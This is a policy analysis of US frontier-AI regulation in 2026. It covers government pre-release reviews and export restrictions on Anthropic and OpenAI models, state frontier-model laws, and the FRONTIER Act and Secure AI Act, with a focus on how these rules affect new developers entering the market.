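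Dean Ball had warned in June that the classified process could become a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," including the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had hired no experts in advance and were left with an "almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported.

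The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims licensing. It can also point out that the export controls concerned a specific security problem and ended once Anthropic dealt with it. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns that reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part.

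One way to settle the dispute is to ask what a company could do if the government never replied. Anthropic could not have legally sold Fable to foreigners after June 12, so that was a license requirement. OpenAI could have legally ignored the request about GPT-5.6, but it had good reason to expect that doing so would bring an order like Anthropic's. That fits the term "de facto licensing" well. Astra is harder to classify, because Altman says OpenAI took part willingly and no company is known to have refused. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." That can be a mild incentive or close to a command, depending on how much a company would lose by falling out of favor.

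Even if this is licensing, it differs a great deal from the standards-based license that OpenAI and others discussed in 2023.

| Feature | A well-designed standards-based license | US clearance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Published threshold | Classified cyber test; the NSA director decides |
| Conditions for release | Published and the same for everyone | Unpublished |
| Deadline | Fixed, with a rule for late decisions | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no known rule for late decisions |
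| Reasons for refusal | Written and tied to a condition | Anthropic's letter gave no specific details |
| Appeal | To the agency or a court | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

The first column describes a better license than anyone had proposed. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also had no deadline or appeal. The clause about enforceable rights is standard in executive orders, and it does not stop a company from suing under another law.

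The lack of a deadline probably matters most to a new company. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that, after GPT-5.6, it was still unclear when the 30 days begin, what would justify extending them and what happens when they run out. It recommends a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. OpenAI's June blueprint would have given developers the same protection.

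### How much time did developers lose?

The delays with known dates were short.

| Model | What the government did | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Required an export license three days after release | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days for all users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | From June 12 | 14 days for some US organizations, longer for other partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days for the public |
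| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed before release | Before September release | None disclosed |

If a model earns its gross profit evenly over a year, 19 days off the market cost about 5% of it, and 13 days cost a little under 4%. The fifth company in the entry model could survive a delay of just under seven weeks, so it would have survived either delay.

If the government took its full 30 days to review a model and a preview like GPT-5.6's followed, the public release would come 43 days late, and the fifth company would be about five days short of the limit. A well-prepared company could shorten the wait by submitting its model before finishing it, as the order allows.

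These figures leave out any effect on customers' later choices. A business that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model on a Friday evening with no warning. After that, it might want a second supplier, which would help other developers, or model weights it could run itself.

OpenAI's own decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have cost it more time than the government did.

### Did any company leave or stay out?

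No frontier developer is known to have left the market because of the reviews. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on September 1 but restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has since released Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. A company badly hurt by regulation would be unlikely to cut its price that much. By Epoch AI's scores, eight companies were within nine months of the best model on September 1, one more than at the end of 2025.

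Anthropic and OpenAI are poor test cases, though. They were two of the three leading developers and could withstand losing several weeks and pay for new filters and a staff of government specialists. A startup with one model and no other revenue might not have survived a sudden suspension, especially if its investors could not tell when the suspension would end.

The order has no exemption for small companies. The threshold depends on how good a model is at hacking, so a startup that built a strong enough closed model would be in the same position as OpenAI. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework only to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A startup planning its first frontier model could not read the terms that some of its larger rivals had seen. In the entry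 model, this is the worst kind of uncertainty because the company must pay for training first.

Open-weight developers are better off in one respect, because the framework does not cover their models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more worried about a "closed AI oligopoly" than about Chinese competition, which is some evidence against the idea that officials wanted to protect the incumbents. The burden falls mainly on American companies with closed models, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights and have little reason to seek Washington's approval. If the reviews became slow enough to drive developers out, a larger share of those remaining would be Chinese or open-weight.

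### Did access to officials help?

Some companies had better access than others. Officials showed the framework to a few selected companies. Lutnick, who had signed the letter releasing Fable, interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting while OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra. There is no direct evidence that this access got any company a faster decision.

Anthropic's experience suggests that access to officials does not guarantee lenient treatment. The company says it worked with the White House and several departments for ten weeks on the approach in the June order, yet it received the harshest treatment of any developer. Retaliation is a possible explanation, since Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February and the two were by then in court over the department's attempt to designate it a supply chain risk. But OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and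 better relations with the administration, had its own release restricted two weeks later. Timing could also explain the difference in severity, because Fable was already public when officials became alarmed, whereas they could ask OpenAI to wait.

Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak that led to the suspension, also sells its own AI models. Without a published standard for how serious a flaw must be to justify a suspension, a company could damage a rival by showing officials a minor one. Nothing suggests that Amazon intended this. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and it helped review the evidence afterwards.

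Conner presents the more serious fears as hypothetical. A president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, block a company while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. Under the current arrangement, the public might never find out if one of these things happened, which is a reason to want published rules and court review.

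### Six months is too short to measure entry

The developers that existed in June 2026 had already paid for their data centers and staff, so they were the least likely to be deterred. xAI and DeepSeek each released a model near the frontier about 17 months after they were founded. If a similar founder had given up because of the events of June 2026, their company's first such model would not have been expected until about November 2027.

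New companies also arrive too rarely for a few months without one to mean much. Since 2024, roughly one company a year has joined the group whose models are within nine months of the best, counting Meta's return. At that rate, there would be about a 60% chance of no newcomer in any given six months, even without government involvement.

The reviews may also have covered few companies so far. If the secret threshold is close to the abilities Anthropic announced in April 2026, a developer nine months behind would first build a covered model around January 2027. If officials' treatment of that developer becomes public, it will be better evidence of how the reviews affect market entry than their treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI.

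## Do rules scaled to a developer's size leave room for entrants?

American rules written since 2025 leave new frontier developers plenty of room, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues. But a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model while it has almost no revenue. Under most of these rules, the government would learn little about such a startup before it released a model.

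### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and none of these laws requires a license. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California and New York classify companies by the same two tests. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a startup owned by a technology giant counts as large as soon as it meets the first test.

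In New York, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Only large developers must register, publish a safety framework and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. California divides the duties similarly but doesn't require registration. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a trade news site.

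Illinois has similar requirements and adds yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million a year, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which does too. All five are probably large frontier developers, although they don't publish the training compute of every model. Microsoft and Amazon would join them by training a big enough model. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have each raised at least $2 billion but probably earn much less than $500 million, so passing 10^26 operations would put them only in the lower tier.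 DeepSeek is close to the frontier but probably in neither tier, because it trains its models with far less compute.

### What New York's registration shows

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to use it. The portal has so far revealed little about how many companies the law covers. Neither the statute nor the state's announcement names any, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). News reports such as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) mention OpenAI and Anthropic as examples but give no count.

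Five to eight companies will probably have to register: the five large American developers and up to three others, such as Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese company. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a company can be covered without having an office there.

Even a complete list would leave out most entrants, because smaller frontier developers don't have to register. A short list would confirm that few companies bear the heaviest duties, but it wouldn't show how many startups are training models above the compute threshold.

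### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in the House would create similar tiers nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said not every AI developer should face the same regulation (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

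The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
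| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report quarterly on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

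A company moves to a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold. Safe Superintelligence could spend all $3 billion it has raised and remain in the lowest tier as long as it sold nothing. In the framework Anthropic proposed in June, either high revenue or high spending was enough.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. To file one, the company only has to identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, and pay the fee. This is a registration rule rather than a license, because nobody can reject a complete statement on the grounds that the company's models look unsafe, and the company can go ahead even if the government never replies.

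A company that enters the large tier after the law is in operation has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. xAI took far longer to produce its voluntary framework, but it had no legal deadline.

The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would protect entrants from a gradual extension of the rules to smaller companies, but it would also prevent the under secretary from extending them to an efficient developer like DeepSeek.

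### Licenses for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors instead of developers. An independent verification organization would need a license from the under secretary before assessing a very large developer. To get one, it would have to submit a plan for measuring risk and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would judge whether its precautions were adequate. The yearly audit of large developers is less demanding because it checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

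The verifier could not stop a release. It would report to the government at least every six months and recommend fixes. The developer would have to answer within 14 days, but the bill itself would not require it to make the fixes. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

The standard is vague. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified later fell short of the standard, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would therefore have reason to recommend too many fixes.

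Government-licensed private regulators are an older idea. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) set it out. The paper was written by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In their scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private companies to regulate AI developers so that the target is met. Each developer must buy regulation from one of these companies but can choose which. The regulators compete to meet the target more cheaply, and the government withdraws the license of any that fails. The paper's main example was protecting commercial drones from attacks that fool their AI models.

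A market of private regulators could suit entrants, since a regulator could specialize in small developers and charge them less. But developers might look for the most lenient regulator. A government can detect leniency by counting failures if they are frequent enough, as drone crashes might be, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen before it acts. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having officials approve each verifier's methods beforehand, which requires much of the expertise that the government hoped to get from the private sector.

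Leading AI companies have proposed a single private regulator, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The regulator would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the industry.

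A brokerage firm generally has to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, and FINRA can expel it. If AI developers had to join a similar body before releasing a model, membership would be a license, and incumbents would probably help decide who got one. That would be closer to the cartel that Andreessen warned about than anything in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework is. The Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn FINRA's decision to refuse a firm membership, and a new AI company would need the same protection.

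### The power to suspend development

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The suspension power would cover all three tiers, so it could be used against a startup with no revenue.

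A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of proof. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. The fifth company in the entry model could survive a 45-day provisional order with about three days to spare, but not a final order after it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

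The bill would make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) notes in its summary. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic's Fable for that reason, although it might have cited a less serious security concern. Anthropic would have received written reasons, a hearing and an end date. But courts generally could not block a provisional order before it became final.

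The secretary may lack the information needed to use its power over companies in the smallest tier. These companies don't register or report on internal use, and their first public report is due only when they release a model. Unless someone reports an incident first, officials might not learn about the model until the day it comes out. A suspension would then be too late if the developer had published the weights.

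### Early access without approval

The Secure AI Act, S.5061, which Democratic Senator Mark Warner unveiled on July 21, sorts models by what they can do rather than companies by size. A company would have to give the National Security Agency its model at least 21 days before release if the model performed well on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests that determine which models qualify.

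The agency would share advice, but the company would not have to follow it or get the agency's approval. The bill doesn't require a company to wait for the agency to finish its tests, so the company could apparently release its model on day 22. A company that failed to provide access could owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available. It would first get notice and seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding.

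The fifth company in the entry model could survive a wait of 21 days. Uncertainty about whether the rules apply could be harder on a new company, because the board could change its tests while the company was training its AI model. The company would also have to register the AI model publicly and transfer its weights securely to the agency.

Under this definition, a well-funded startup with no revenue would be covered as soon as it had a dangerous model to release, but not if it used the model only internally.

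### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026. Both will expire in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's proposals were unlikely to pass this session in their original form.

The FRONTIER Act is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but not its full text.

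The July bill would keep states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

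Democrats take over the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January, with Frank Pallone in line to lead it (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). A stricter version therefore has a better chance in the House than it did in July, but it would still have to get past the Senate and President Trump.

The industry argues that AI needs one national rule because conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this case on December 1 (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument may be right about AI products generally, but it is weak for frontier laws, which require little of smaller developers. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports can also usually meet California's 15-day deadline.

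### How long an exemption lasts

A revenue exemption helps a frontier developer only in its first years. In the entry model, a company with a fixed cost of $1 billion needs at least $1 billion in gross profit to survive. If it keeps 40 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that serves its customers, as Anthropic did in 2025, it needs at least $2.5 billion in revenue, five times the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

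A developer of that size can't cover its own costs without outgrowing the exemption. The exemption therefore changes when such companies start paying to comply, but not how many of them the market can support in the long run.

If a license covered only large developers, a new company could release its first models, find customers and hire compliance staff before any regulator could refuse or delay it. A refusal or delay would hurt the company most in those early years. The exemption might not last long, though. A company whose revenue grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's recently did, would go from $50 million to $500 million in one year.

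### The cost at the line

A company just below a revenue threshold can save money by staying there. Suppose that crossing a $500 million threshold adds $2 million a year in compliance costs. At a 40% margin, the company needs $5 million in extra revenue to cover them, or 1% of the threshold. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid that. If crossing added $200 million a year, perhaps because the law required much better security, the company would need another $500 million in revenue. It might then choose to stay small for years, or sell itself to an incumbent.

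The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is much lower, at $50 million over three years, but the upper tier covers only developers that also have $1 billion in AI spending. One big contract could push a startup over the revenue threshold, but investors who had put up $1 billion would be unlikely to hold back sales to avoid an audit and some reports.

A company could also stop training just short of 10^26 operations. Under the assumptions used earlier for xAI's data center, a training run of that size costs about $140 million in rented computing, and using slightly less would barely weaken the model. Limiting compute this way is easier than giving up revenue, so the compute threshold probably distorts companies' decisions more than the revenue threshold does. As algorithms improve, a company will also lose less by staying below the compute threshold.

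When a rule counts affiliates toward a developer's size, a startup can sell a large company a minority stake and keep its lower tier, but it loses that tier if it sells control. That gives founders a small reason to stay independent, which helps preserve the number of separate developers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary." Read literally, it would exclude a parent company that owned its AI subsidiary directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

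### Could a license use the same tiers?

Congress could require licenses only from large developers and just reporting from the rest. In September 2026, a license requirement using the state laws' revenue threshold would probably have covered all five American companies within nine months of the frontier, assuming each had trained a model above the compute threshold. It would have exempted Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, the kinds of startup that a license was most likely to discourage.

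Exemptions would reduce safety because officials could not refuse permission to an exempt company, however dangerous its model was. They could order it to stop if they had a suspension power like the FRONTIER Act's, but they would have to learn of the danger in time and prove it. Few companies would be in this gap. But a new company may have weaker security and less testing experience than an incumbent, and a company that sells nothing has no customers to notice problems.

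Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to have a federal charter. A new agency would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve the others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Classifying companies by value would put a highly valued startup in the upper tier even if it had no revenue. But Safe Superintelligence would then need Congress's approval before it had a product, and Congress could reject a company that met the standards.

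Covering any company with either high revenue or high spending would be a better way to close most of the gap. The fees and paperwork would add little to the costs of a startup that had spent $1 billion. Some startups would still not be covered, because a company can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations long before it has spent $1 billion.

Congress could also license every developer above the compute threshold but lighten the burden on small companies. They could pay no fee, file shorter reports and get free government testing with a guaranteed deadline. A dangerous model would still have to pass the same tests whoever built it. This would give up little safety, but small companies would still face the highest cost, which is security. A spy has as much reason to steal a startup's model as an equally capable one from Google, so security has to match the model's capability, not the company's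 revenue. A small developer would need help to afford it, such as space in a secure, government-owned data center.
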